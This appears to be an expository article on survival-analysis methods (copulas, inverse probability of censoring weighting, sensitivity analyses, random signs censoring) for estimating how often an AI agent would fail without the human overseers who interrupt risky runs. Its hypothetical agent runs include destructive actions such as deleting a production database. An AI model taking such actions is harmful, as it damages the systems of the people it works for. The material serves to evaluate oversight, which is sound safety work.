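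Slud and Rubinstein think the method is most useful for setting bounds, since an analyst may be able to give a plausible range for ρ without knowing it exactly. They applied it to 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lungs, treating a heart attack as the event of interest and the other causes as censoring. Peterson's bounds on the probability of getting past 51 months without a fatal heart attack were 17% and 43%. Assuming ρ was between 1/2 and 2 narrowed them to 26% and 36%.

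The same assumption would mislead the company badly. Continuing to place all the interventions at minute 15, and keeping ρ constant after that, its log gives these results:

| Assumed ρ | Averted failures among 400 interruptions | Unsupervised failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.245% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 47 | 0.71% |
| 290 | 120 | 1.44% |
| 500 | 183 | 2.07% |
| No limit | 400 | 4.24% |

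The estimate reaches the true rate only if the analyst assumes that ρ, the hazard of interrupted runs relative to the others, is about 290. Limiting ρ to 2 is less cautious than it sounds, because it implies that only one of the 400 interventions averted a failure. The ratio rises with the overseers' skill at choosing which runs to stop, so a limit on ρ is also a limit on that skill.

Slud and Rubinstein suggest choosing the range by comparing known risk factors between patients who left a study and those who stayed. This is harder with a log that records only when and how each run ended. An analyst with richer records could instead weight the uninterrupted runs by their recorded history, so that they also represent similar runs that overseers stopped. Another possible assumption, random signs censoring, is that an overseer's chance of catching a failure doesn't depend on when the failure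 would have happened.

### Assuming a copula

A copula is a function that joins two separate probability distributions into a joint one. Let S(x) be the probability that X exceeds x, and R(z) the probability that Z exceeds z. A copula C then gives the probability that both are true:

P(X > x and Z > z) = C(S(x), R(z)).

If X and Z are independent, the copula C multiplies the two probabilities. Other copulas represent cases where early failures tend to occur with early interventions, or with late ones. An analyst can therefore assume how X and Z depend on each other without assuming anything about the shape of S or R.

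Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, show that if the copula is known, competing-risks data identify the survival curve. Their method is called the copula-graphic estimator, and Rivest and Wells (2001), in *A Martingale Approach to the Copula-Graphic Estimator for the Survival Function*, found an explicit formula for it for a common class of copulas. The Clayton copula, which belongs to this class, shows how it works. Setting both times to t, it links the share of runs still going, G(t), to the two curves that the analyst wants to know:

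S(t)^(−α) + R(t)^(−α) − 1 = G(t)^(−α).

α sets the strength of the dependence. The analyst goes through the log in chronological order. At each failure, G drops and R stays the same, so S^(−α) must rise by as much as G^(−α) does. At each intervention, S stays the same and only R changes to match the drop in G.

Kendall's τ is a common measure of how strongly a run's failure time and stopping time depend on each other. Two runs agree if the one that would have failed earlier is also the one that the overseer would have stopped earlier. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 0 under independence and 1 if the order is always the same. For the Clayton copula with parameter α, τ = α/(α + 2).

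In the ten-run example, setting α = 2 gives τ = 0.5. The failure at minute 8 lowers G from 1 to 0.9, which raises both G⁻² and S⁻² from 1 to 1.235. The three interventions then lower G to 0.6 but leave S⁻² unchanged. The failure at minute 20 lowers G from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises G⁻² by 1.222, from 2.778 to 4. Adding the same amount to S⁻² gives 2.457, so S is 0.64 and the failure rate is 36%. With α = 8, or τ = 0.8, the same steps give 48%, close to Peterson's upper bound of 50%. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the Kaplan–Meier figure of 25%.

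The analyst also has to choose a family of copulas. The Gumbel copula follows a similar rule:

(−ln S)ᵏ + (−ln R)ᵏ = (−ln G)ᵏ, with τ = 1 − 1/k.

Baur, Pauly and Emura (2026), in *Permutation Tests Based on the Copula‐Graphic Estimator*, report a finding by Zheng and Klein that the choice of family matters relatively little, provided that the analyst gets the strength of dependence about right. This is true of the ten runs. For the company's log, it is false:

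| Estimated failure rate | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, Clayton | 25% | 36% | 48% |
| Ten runs, Gumbel | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| Company, Clayton | 0.245% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Company, Gumbel | 0.245% | 1.04% | 2.87% |

With Kendall's τ at 0.8, the Gumbel copula gives a failure rate about ten times as high as the Clayton copula does. Under the Clayton copula, the dependence is mostly among runs in which failure and intervention would both come late. Under the Gumbel copula, the runs that would fail earliest are also especially likely to be those that overseers would stop earliest. About 96% of the company's runs finish before either event, so the log covers only the earliest part of both distributions, where failure and intervention are nearly independent under the Clayton copula. Kendall's τ doesn't capture this difference because it averages over all pairs of runs,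 and for most pairs it depends on what would have happened long after the job was done.

A Gumbel copula is probably closer to how good overseers behave, and with a τ of about 0.59 it would give the company the correct answer. But the log gives no evidence for choosing it over the Clayton copula, or for choosing 0.59 over any other value.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Survival Prognostic Prediction with Gene Selection* (Yeh, Liao and Emura, 2023) deals with this uncertainty by repeating an analysis of lung cancer patients with Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas at many strengths of dependence. The analysis tests whether a genetic score separates patients with good and poor prospects, and the paper counts the conclusion as robust if the two groups' survival curves stay apart under every copula and strength. An analyst could compare two agents in this way. For a single agent's failure rate, repeating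 the analysis under different copulas gives a wide range of answers, as the table shows.

### Estimating the dependence from the data

Some statistical models can estimate the strength of dependence from competing-risks data because they also assume particular shapes for the distributions of X and Z. This is consistent with Tsiatis's theorem, which applies when no such shapes are assumed.

In Tsiatis's exponential example, the estimate of dependence rests on the assumed model. Lindqvist notes that if the analyst assumes a joint distribution of the form exp(−λx − μz − νxz), the data identify λ, μ and ν, where ν measures the dependence. The recorded failure hazard in the example rises steadily, as 0.1 + 0.02t. Because X has a constant hazard under the assumed model, the rise can only come from dependence, which gives ν = 0.02. A model with independent times fits equally well. In that model,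 the hazard rises because the agent becomes more likely to fail as a run goes on, and ν is zero.

To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how the agent's hazard changes during an unsupervised run. Zhao found that this is unsettled for AI agents, and the analyst can't learn it from the company's log, which covers only supervised runs.

The software package *Copula Based Cox Proportional Hazards Models for Dependent Censoring* estimates the dependence between failure and censoring times for Frank, Gumbel and normal copulas, but it requires the censoring time to follow a Weibull or lognormal distribution. For an agent, the censoring time is how long overseers take to step in, and there is no obvious reason why it should follow either distribution.

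Cure models fit agents better because they allow for subjects that never have the event, and most of the company's runs would never have failed. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) derives conditions under which the data identify such a model. These conditions allow a wider choice of distributions than before, but the analyst still has to make that choice.

Even knowing both distributions would not always reveal the dependence. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012) proves that different symmetric copulas can produce the same data even when S and R are known exactly. The data do identify the copula within many narrower families. When the distribution of X is unknown, as it is for the company, the analyst needs to know the distribution of Z and to assume that the type of ending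 is unrelated to its timing. For the company, this means that interventions would have to make up the same proportion of early endings as of late ones.

The problem becomes easier if the analyst sometimes sees both when an overseer would step in and when the agent fails. In some medical studies, doctors can't observe a relapse after a patient dies, but they can still observe a death after a relapse. *Conditional copula graphic estimator for semi-competing risks data* (2026) uses such data to estimate the copula instead of assuming it. The company could collect something similar by asking overseers to mark when they would have stepped in but let some harmless-looking runs continue. To apply the result to runs that overseers did stop, the company would have to assume the same dependence between the two times in both groups, which is doubtful if overseers let only harmless-looking runs continue.

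### What other information about the runs can add

Logs often contain covariates, which are facts about each job, such as the size of the codebase. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, the non-identification result no longer holds for two standard kinds of regression model that use covariates. These conditions again include assumptions about the model's form.

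Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, avoid assuming either a copula or the shape of the curves, and in return they estimate less. They need two continuous covariates, u and v, that affect when the agent would fail but affect neither when the overseer would step in nor the copula. This is called an exclusion restriction. Under it, the share of runs still going is

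G(t | u, v) = C(S(t | u, v), R(t)).

A small change in u changes G by the resulting change in S, multiplied by the slope of C with respect to its first input. A small change in v does the same, with the same slope. Dividing one by the other cancels the unknown slope:

(∂G/∂u) / (∂G/∂v) = (∂S/∂u) / (∂S/∂v).

The left side can be computed entirely from the log. If u is the size of the codebase and v is the length of the instructions, the company could learn, for example, that one more unit of u affects the agent's unsupervised survival three times as much as one more unit of v, but not the size of either effect or the survival probability itself. Shih and colleagues say that their assumptions are too weak to identify S, R or C.

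The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with a true ratio of 1 and strong dependence (τ = 0.8, Gumbel copula), the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0.54 to 1.55 with 5,000 observations, and from 0.77 to 1.29 with 25,000. Between 63% and 79% of the simulated observations ended in the event of interest, whereas only 0.24% of the company's runs ended in a recorded failure. The company would therefore probably need far more runs to learn anything useful about failures.

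A related 2025 result by Hiabu and colleagues, which Shih and colleagues review, comes closer to identifying the unsupervised rate. If one covariate affects only failures and another affects only interventions, the data identify the strength of dependence between failures and interventions within a given family of copulas. But the analyst still has to choose the family, and the choice between Clayton and Gumbel could change the company's estimate tenfold.

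Exclusion restrictions are also hard to defend when the overseers are good. If large codebases make the agent fail sooner, attentive overseers will see signs of trouble and step in sooner too. Codebase size then affects Z as well as X, which breaks the restriction. The restriction is more believable when overseers step in on a fixed schedule or at random, but those interventions would tend to be unrelated to failure, so the company could use the Kaplan–Meier estimator instead.

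## What if the logs contain everything the overseer reacted to?

An overseer usually stops a run because of something they saw, such as a command aimed at a production system (the live system that customers use) or a test that keeps failing. Many agent logs record such cues. If the logs contained all of them, an analyst could estimate how each interrupted run would have ended by matching it with uninterrupted runs that looked the same up to the interruption.

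### The assumption

Divide each run into steps, for instance one for each tool call. Let Hⱼ be everything the log records about a run up to step j, and let Y be 1 if the run would fail when left alone and 0 if it would succeed. Among runs that are still going at step j with the same history, the chance of an intervention must not depend on Y:

P(intervention at step j | Hⱼ, Y) = P(intervention at step j | Hⱼ).

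Under this assumption, overseers can still be good at spotting trouble, as long as they rely on signs that are in the log. Suppose two runs have each edited a production configuration file and failed the same two tests. The assumption holds if an overseer stops one of them because she happened to be looking at it, but fails if she stops it because the agent's explanation seems confused and the log doesn't store explanations.

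Survival analysts call this conditionally independent censoring. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) describes it as independence between the event time and the censoring time among subjects with the same recorded characteristics. In causal inference the usual term is exchangeability, which Hernán and Robins (2020) discuss in *Causal Inference* as one of the conditions for learning about causes from observational data. The assumption cannot be tested from the log, because Tsiatis's proof applies separately within each group of runs that share a history.

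Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, list two further conditions for the medical version of this problem. The first is consistency, which for an agent means that the recorded outcome of an uninterrupted run is the outcome it would have had with no overseer. This would be false if overseers often gave the agent hints that weren't logged as interventions. The second is positivity, which requires that every kind of run has some chance of going uninterrupted.

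### Inverse probability of censoring weighting

In 1986 the statistician James Robins proposed viewing censoring as a treatment that some patients receive. Estimating what would have happened without censoring then becomes a causal question about the treatment plan "never censored". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky built on this idea in 1992 with inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW). Applied to an agent's logs, IPCW weights each uninterrupted run to represent both itself and similar runs that overseers stopped.

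Let pⱼ be the chance that overseers intervene at step j in a run with history Hⱼ. A run gets through m steps without an intervention with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ), and its weight is the inverse of that:

W = 1 / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)].

Here m is the step at which the run finished or failed. If the chances of intervention at a run's three steps were 10%, 20% and 50%, the run had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% chance of being left alone. Its weight is about 2.8, so it stands for itself and 1.8 interrupted runs. To estimate the unsupervised failure rate, the analyst adds up the weights of the uninterrupted runs that failed and divides by the total number of runs, including the interrupted ones.

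To see why this works, start at the last step. Suppose 100 runs reach it with the same history and overseers stop 50 of them. Under the assumption, the 50 that continue are as likely to fail as the 50 that overseers stopped, so counting each of them twice gives the expected number of failures among all 100. In symbols, let R be 1 if the run gets past the last step without an intervention, and 0 otherwise. Then

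E[RY/(1 − pₘ) | Hₘ] = P(R = 1 | Hₘ) × E[Y | Hₘ] / (1 − pₘ) = E[Y | Hₘ].

The first equality uses the assumption, and the second holds because P(R = 1 | Hₘ) is 1 − pₘ. This in effect recovers the results of every run that reached the last step, so the analyst can treat the step before it the same way. Each repetition accounts for one more factor in the weight, and working back through the first step gives E[Y], the unsupervised failure rate.

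In practice nobody knows pⱼ, so the analyst estimates it, often with a logistic regression that predicts interventions from the history. If that model is wrong, the weights are wrong too.

Suppose the only relevant information in the company's logs is whether each run touched production systems. Overseers interrupted 300 of the 1,000 runs that did and 100 of the 9,000 that didn't.

| | Runs | Interrupted | Uninterrupted | Recorded failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
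|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 14 | 1.43 | 20.0 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 8,900 | 10 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 24 | | 30.1 |

Each uninterrupted production run gets a weight of 1,000/700, or about 1.43, because it represents that many production runs. The estimated unsupervised failure rate is 30.1 in 10,000, or 0.30%. This is higher than the 0.25% the company gets by treating all interruptions as unrelated to failure, but far below the true rate of 1.44%.

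The table assumes the overseer decides only once, before anything could go wrong. If all the interventions came at minute 15 and half of each group's failures had already happened by then, those early failures should have a weight of 1, because overseers had not yet stopped any similar runs. The estimate then drops to 0.27%.

An analyst who wants a full survival curve must also decide how to use the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, compared six ways of doing so. In simulations, a weighted form of the Kaplan–Meier method performed well, especially when there were few events or a lot of censoring. At each failure time s, it estimates the hazard as

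(total weight of runs that fail at s) / (total weight of runs still under observation at s),

with every weight recalculated for time s. The analyst then multiplies the survival shares together as usual.

Some of the alternatives wouldn't work for the company. One takes a separate weighted average at each moment, so the survival curve can rise, as if failed runs had recovered. Another uses only recorded failures, dividing the weighted failures after time t by all the weighted failures. It requires that observers could in principle have seen every failure, however late. But the company's jobs end after 30 minutes and most never fail, so this method would put the failure rate at 100%.

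### The g-formula and doubly robust estimation

Weighting requires a model of the overseers. The g-formula, which Robins introduced in 1986, instead requires a model of the runs. When there is only one point at which overseers might step in, it is

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(failure | h, uninterrupted) × P(h),

where the sum covers every possible history h. For the company, this is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.112% = 0.30%. The result matches the weighted one because, with two groups and no further modelling, the two methods amount to the same arithmetic.

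They differ when runs have many steps and the analyst has to fill gaps with models. With two steps, the g-formula becomes

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(failure | h₁, h₂, uninterrupted) × P(h₂ | h₁, uninterrupted so far) × P(h₁),

where h₁ is the history at the first step and h₂ is what the log adds by the second. The analyst must therefore model how runs develop as well as how they end. In effect, the models simulate runs in which no overseer ever steps in.

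This is hard to do for an agent, whose history is a long series of commands and outputs. A model of the overseers is probably easier to build, since the company has 400 interventions to learn from but only 24 failures. The g-formula has also caused problems in medicine. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* explains that when a treatment has no effect, common statistical models for the two parts of the formula often cannot both be correct, so a large enough study will find an effect anyway.

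Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Let q(h) be the predicted chance that a run with history h fails, and p(h) the estimated chance that overseers interrupt it. R is 1 for an uninterrupted run and 0 for an interrupted one. With a single decision per run, the estimate is the average over all runs of

q(h) + R × (Y − q(h)) / (1 − p(h)).

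The first term is the g-formula's prediction. The second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors from uninterrupted runs. This correction averages zero if the predictions are right, even when the weights are wrong, and it removes any error in the predictions if the weights are right.

Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that 1% of production runs and 0.1% of the others will fail. The g-formula alone then gives 10 + 9 = 19 failures. The analyst's predictions imply 7 failures among the 700 uninterrupted production runs, but there were 14, so the correction adds 7 × 1.43 = 10. The correction for the other runs adds 1.1, which brings the total back to 30.1. If the analyst also gave every run the same weight, 10,000/9,600, the total would be 27.4, because both the predictions and the weights would be wrong.

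For runs with many decisions, the doubly robust formula includes a correction at each step. Keogh and van Geloven leave such an extension of their method to future work and note that it would require modelling how the recorded data change over time.

### Cues that the logs lack

Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but not against missing information. All three methods give the company an estimate of 0.30%, because all three assume that an interrupted production run was as likely to fail as an uninterrupted one. They imply that 6 of the 400 interruptions averted a failure, when 120 did. The overseers used cues that the logs lack to decide which runs to stop.

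Better logs would improve the estimate. Suppose the company also recorded whether the agent's tests were failing halfway through each production run. They were failing in 400 of the 1,000 runs. Overseers stopped 280 of those, and 9 of the 120 that continued failed. Tests were passing in the other 600 runs. Overseers stopped 20 of those, and 5 of the remaining 580 failed. The weighted number of failures in production is now 9 × 400/120 + 5 × 600/580 ≈ 35, instead of 20, and the overall estimate rises from 0.30% to 0.45%. The estimate rises because the log now contains one of the cues the overseers were using, even though the agent and the overseers are the same.

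A medical simulation shows how large the error from a missing cue can be. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated patients, half of whom received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome. Higher-risk patients were more likely to be treated. The researchers then used weighted data from the untreated patients to check a model that predicted risk without treatment. The model was accurate on average, so the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes should have been 1.00.

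When the data included everything that affected treatment, weighting gave a ratio of 1.00. Leaving out one risk factor lowered the ratio to 0.87, 0.67 or 0.38, depending on how strongly that factor affected the outcome. In the worst case, each one-standard-deviation increase in the hidden factor multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by about six. The company's error is even larger, since 0.30% is 21% of the true rate.

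Weighting on incomplete records usually helps, but in these three scenarios it did slightly worse than dropping the treated patients. In a different set of simulations, Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated their method's assumptions. In 58 of 64 comparisons, the method still had less bias than using only the patients who had followed the treatment plan.

### When overseers always step in

If overseers stop every run in which the agent tries to delete a production database, there are no uninterrupted runs of that kind to learn from. This violates positivity, since the weight would be 1/0, and more data collected under the same oversight won't fix it. An analyst who overlooks this and adds up the weights of the recorded failures will in effect assume that none of the stopped runs would have failed.

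Weighting becomes unreliable even before overseers stop 100% of similar runs. A run's weight is 2 if overseers stop half of similar runs, 10 if they stop 90%, 100 if they stop 99%, and 1,000 if they stop 99.9%. Suppose 100 of the company's production runs tried to delete a database, and overseers stopped 99 of them. The remaining run has a weight of 100. If it fails, it adds one percentage point to the company's estimated failure rate, and if it succeeds, it adds nothing. If half of these 100 runs would have failed, they should add half a percentage point. Weighting would give that answer on average over many repetitions, but never in any single one. Small modelling errors also matter, because estimating the overseers' stopping rate at 98% instead of 99% halves the weight.

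Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which nearly all patients above a certain risk received treatment. Their estimates of the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes still averaged 0.98, close to the true value of 1.00. But their standard deviation rose from 0.13 to 0.44, so the estimate from a single study could easily have been wrong by half.

A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, for instance at the 99th percentile. According to course notes from UC Davis, this adds a small bias but can greatly reduce the variance, and analysts should report results with and without the cap. In the simulation, a cap at the 98th percentile reduced the standard deviation to 0.17. For an agent with rare failures, however, the bias may not be small. The runs with the largest weights most resemble the ones overseers stop, so capping their weights removes much of the evidence about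 dangerous runs. If the surviving database run failed and the analyst capped its weight at 10, it would count as 10 failures instead of 100.

Reporting the affected runs separately is safer. If overseers stopped all 100 database runs, the analyst could apply weighting to the other 9,900 runs and Peterson's bounds to the 100 stopped runs, which would give a range for the overall failure rate one percentage point wide.

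There is a tension between positivity and the assumption that the log contains every relevant cue. The more the analyst knows about what overseers react to, the better they can predict each intervention, and the closer the predicted chances get to 0 or 1. An automated check that blocks every action with a risk score above 0.8 is an extreme case. If the log stores the score, it contains everything the check reacted to, but no action with a score above 0.8 ever goes ahead. Weighting works only if similar runs sometimes get different treatment for reasons unrelated to how they would end, such as an overseer being at lunch. (Differences between overseers are another possible source of such variation.)

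A company can also create the variation deliberately. If it lets through a random 1 in 20 of the flagged actions whose damage would be easy to undo, the weight for those runs is exactly 20, and the company doesn't have to model the check.

### Medical predictions distorted by treatment

Doctors use prediction models to decide who needs treatment, so they want to know each patient's risk without it. But the patients in the records often received treatment, especially if they looked likely to get worse. A model fitted to those records can underestimate how dangerous a condition is without treatment.

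Liver transplants are an example. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in eight European countries, ranks patients by a score called MELD, based on three blood tests. A higher score means a greater risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Patients with high scores receive organs first, so many leave the waiting list before anyone can observe how long they would have survived without a transplant. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* (de Ferrante, van Rosmalen et al., 2024) studied 13,274 patients with cirrhosis. Within 90 days of a recorded score between 25 and 35, 44% received a transplant, while 27% died or became too ill for one.

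Earlier revisions of the score had treated transplants as uninformative censoring. De Ferrante and colleagues instead weighted patients by the inverse of their estimated chance of remaining on the list. This raised the estimated 90-day risk of death for a patient with a score of 30 from 53.8% to 64.9%. The correction hardly changed how patients ranked by sickness, but the absolute risks matter because Eurotransplant uses them to set priorities for patients with other diseases.

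Nobody can check the 64.9% against the true risk, and it may still be too low if surgeons also reacted to signs of decline that the registry didn't record. The relative change is modest compared with the company's sixfold gap, mainly because a risk already above 50% cannot double.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, have a smaller effect on the records. In *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 2.97 million patients in England who were not taking statins at the start. Of these, 5.7% later began taking them. A model that ignored these later prescriptions put 22.6% of patients above a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, a common threshold for offering treatment. Weighting to adjust for the prescriptions raised the estimate to 26.2%.

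Sperrin and colleagues also tested the predictions on patients who never took statins. The calibration error, which is zero for a model that is right on average, fell from 0.110 to 0.003. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because patients whom doctors never put on statins are not typical of all patients. Keogh and van Geloven single out this kind of test as prone to selection bias. Checking an estimate of the agent's unsupervised failure rate against only the runs that overseers left alone would have the same problem.

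In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) took the effect of statins from randomised trials instead of estimating it from patient records. The trials had found a 25% reduction in risk, which they applied to the records of 1.68 million people, 14% of whom started statins during the study. With this correction, the average predicted ten-year risk for 65-year-old men rose only from 17.3% to 18.5%. The change was small because statins remove only a quarter of the risk and a minority of patients started them. Supervised agents are more like the patients waiting for a liver, because an overseer who takes over a run can remove nearly all of its risk, and chooses the worst runs.

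### Allowing for unrecorded cues

An analyst who suspects that the log is incomplete can test how the estimate changes under different assumptions about how much the missing cues matter. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) presents a method that adjusts for the recorded factors and then shows how the result changes with different assumed amounts of remaining dependence between failure and censoring. The paper illustrates the method with data from an AIDS trial.

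A simple version for the company uses one number, k. Suppose that interrupted runs would have been k times as likely to fail as uninterrupted runs in the same group. In production, 2% of uninterrupted runs failed, so each interrupted run would have had a 2k% chance of failing. The total number of unsupervised failures is then

24 + k × (300 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.00112) = 24 + 6.11k.

| k | Averted failures | Share of interruptions that were needed | Unsupervised failure rate |
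|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 31 | 8% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 61 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 12.4 | 76 | 19% | 1.00% |
| 20 | 122 | 31% | 1.46% |

Setting k to 1 gives the weighted estimate, and setting it to about 20 gives the true failure rate. Without separating the runs that touched production from those that didn't, k would have to be 120 to give the true rate. Recording which runs touched production therefore leaves much less for unrecorded cues to explain. Adding the test results would reduce the necessary k to about 6.

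The value of k can differ between groups. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* applies a similar adjustment to a survey of tuberculosis and HIV in which some people had no HIV test result. One analysis used the same departure from the standard assumption for everyone with a missing result, and another let the departure depend on self-reported HIV status. The company could likewise use a higher k in production, where overseers probably watch more closely.

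The paper also mentions that the company could assign probabilities to the different values of k to get a single estimate. If the company thought k was equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20, its average estimate would be 0.95%. But that number would depend heavily on the probabilities chosen, so the company should publish them too.

Often the company only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. It can use a tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. The evoke trials in Alzheimer's disease included such analyses, according to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*. If the limit is 1%, the tipping point is a k of about 12, so the company could report that the agent meets the limit unless interrupted runs were more than about 12 times as likely to fail as uninterrupted runs of the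 same kind.

Whether 12 is reassuring depends on what values of k are plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows one way to judge this, using a simulated study in which some patients never returned a questionnaire about their health. The treatment's apparent benefit would vanish if the missing patients in the treatment group were 7.2 points worse off than predicted. The recorded differences between patients who replied and those who didn't were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so the paper says a further hidden difference of 7.2 points might be at the edge of what is plausible.

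The same comparison is less reassuring for the company. Among its uninterrupted runs, those in production failed 18 times as often as the rest, so one recorded fact, whether a run was in production, already makes a bigger difference than the 12-fold tipping point. An unrecorded cue that prompts an overseer to stop a run could easily make a 12-fold difference too.

Allowing for chance also lowers the tipping point. In the questionnaire study, the benefit stopped being statistically significant at about 4.7 points, before it vanished at 7.2. The company's 2% failure rate in production is based on only 14 failures, so the true rate for uninterrupted runs could plausibly be 3%. If it is, a k of about 8 would be enough to reach the 1% limit.

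Most people have no intuition about k, but they can discuss how many interruptions were needed to avert a failure. The agent exceeds the 1% limit if more than 19% of the 400 interruptions were needed. The company could ask engineers to review 50 randomly chosen interruptions and judge how each run would have ended. Since 30% of the interruptions were needed, accurate reviewers would find about 15 in the sample, compared with 9 or 10 for an agent at the limit. The reviewers could misjudge some runs, but their findings would give the company a reason to doubt that k is 1.

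## What if overseers catch a fixed share of coming failures?

A maintenance crew may notice a noise or vibration and service a machine before it breaks, without writing down what they noticed. Engineers then cannot weight the records by what the crew noticed, so some have instead made an assumption about how good the crew is at catching failures.

### Random signs censoring

Cooke (1993), in *The total time on test statistic and age-dependent censoring*, proposed an assumption now known as random signs censoring. Suppose a machine gives some warning before it fails, and the crew's chance of noticing does not depend on the machine's age. As before, let X be the time at which the machine would fail if left alone, and Z the time at which the crew would step in. The assumption is that the crew catches the same share q of failures whenever they are due:

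P(Z < X | X = x) = q for every x.

The name refers to the sign of Z − X, which is negative when the crew acts before the failure. X and Z can still be closely related. For example, a crew that catches a third of all failures, always exactly one day before they would happen, satisfies the assumption.

It follows that the recorded failure times have the same distribution as all the would-be failure times, including those of the machines that the crew saved. The proof takes one line:

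P(X ≤ t | X < Z) = P(X ≤ t) × P(X < Z) / P(X < Z) = P(X ≤ t).

The first step uses the assumption that whether X comes before Z is independent of X.

For example, suppose 60 pumps would each fail at the end of month 1, 2 or 3, and the crew services a third of each month's group in time.

| Month of failure if left alone | Pumps | Serviced in time | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (20%) | 4 | 8 (20%) |
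| 2 | 24 (40%) | 8 | 16 (40%) |
| 3 | 24 (40%) | 8 | 16 (40%) |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The recorded failures are fewer, but their timing is right, so an analyst can tell from it that 20% of pumps would fail by the end of month 1 and 60% by the end of month 2. If the crew did 8 of its services in the middle of month 1, 8 in the middle of month 2 and 4 in the middle of month 3, the Kaplan–Meier estimates would be too low, at 15% and 53%, because the method treats the serviced pumps as no closer to failure than the others.

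If overseers prevent a share q of coming failures, the total number of failures that would have occurred without them is the number of recorded failures divided by 1 − q. In the pump example, 40 of the 60 pumps failed and service prevented a failure in the other 20, so q is 20/60 and the total is 40/(1 − 1/3) = 60.

### A condition that the records must meet

Every service comes before the failure it prevents. Under random signs censoring, the prevented failures have the same timing as the recorded ones, so services must tend to come earlier than recorded failures. Cooke proved an exact version of this, which Lindqvist and Skogsrud (2006), in *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Wiener Processes*, restate. For times that vary continuously, some random signs model fits the records if and only if

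P(X ≤ t | X < Z) < P(Z ≤ t | Z < X) for every t > 0.

The left side is the share of all recorded failures that have happened by time t, and the right side is the share of all recorded services that have happened by then. The pumps fail only at the ends of months, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they show the pattern. By the end of month 1, 20% of the failures and 40% of the services have happened, and by the end of month 2, 60% of the failures and 80% of the services have.

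An analyst can use the condition to rule out the assumption. Suppose again that all 400 interventions in the invented company's log came at minute 15, with 12 of the 24 recorded failures before then and 12 after. Just before minute 15, the log contains half the failures and none of the interventions, so no random signs model fits. That conclusion is correct, because overseers who step in only at minute 15 catch none of the failures due earlier and 120 of the 132 due later.

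Records that meet the condition don't confirm the assumption, because by Tsiatis's theorem a model with independent times would fit them equally well. The pump records fit both 20% and 15% failing by the end of month 1. Choosing 20% requires a reason from outside the records to think that the crew's catch rate is constant.

### The repair alert model

Random signs censoring describes how often the crew acts in time, but not how early. Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003), in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*, add the timing in what they call the repair alert model. Consider a machine that would fail at time x and that the crew will service first. The probability that the service comes by time z is

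P(Z ≤ z | Z < X, X = x) = G(z)/G(x), for z between 0 and x.

G starts at zero and increases. Its slope g is the repair alert function, which is high when the crew is especially alert.

A simple choice is G(t) = t^β. If β is 1, the service is equally likely to come at any moment before the failure. If β is 4 and a machine would fail at hour 20, the service has only a (10/20)⁴ = 6% chance of coming in the first 10 hours. On average, the service comes when the machine has used up β/(β + 1) of its life, which is 80% when β is 4. A plant manager would want a high q, which means few breakdowns, and a high β, which means the crew rarely services machines with a lot of life left.

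Langseth and Lindqvist (2002), in *A Maintenance Model for Components Exposed to Several Failure Mechanisms*, instead model the crew's alertness as proportional to the machine's hazard. They call this a "coarse but somewhat reasonable description" of a competent crew.

An analyst can't use the timing of services to check whether the catch rate is constant. Whenever the records meet Cooke's condition, a repair alert function fits them exactly, and it is unique apart from a constant factor. A poor fit is possible only if the analyst also restricts the shape of G or of the failure distribution.

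### Aircraft radios

*Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times under Preventive Maintenance* (Lindqvist and Langseth, 2004) applies the model to data published in 1958 on 369 of one airline's radios. The airline removed radios that seemed to have failed and sent them to a maintenance centre, which confirmed 218 failures and found that another 107 radios worked properly. The remaining 44 stayed in service until 630 hours, when the airline removed any radio regardless of its condition.

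Lindqvist and Langseth counted the confirmed failures as X and the unconfirmed ones as Z. They assumed a constant hazard and G(t) = t^β.

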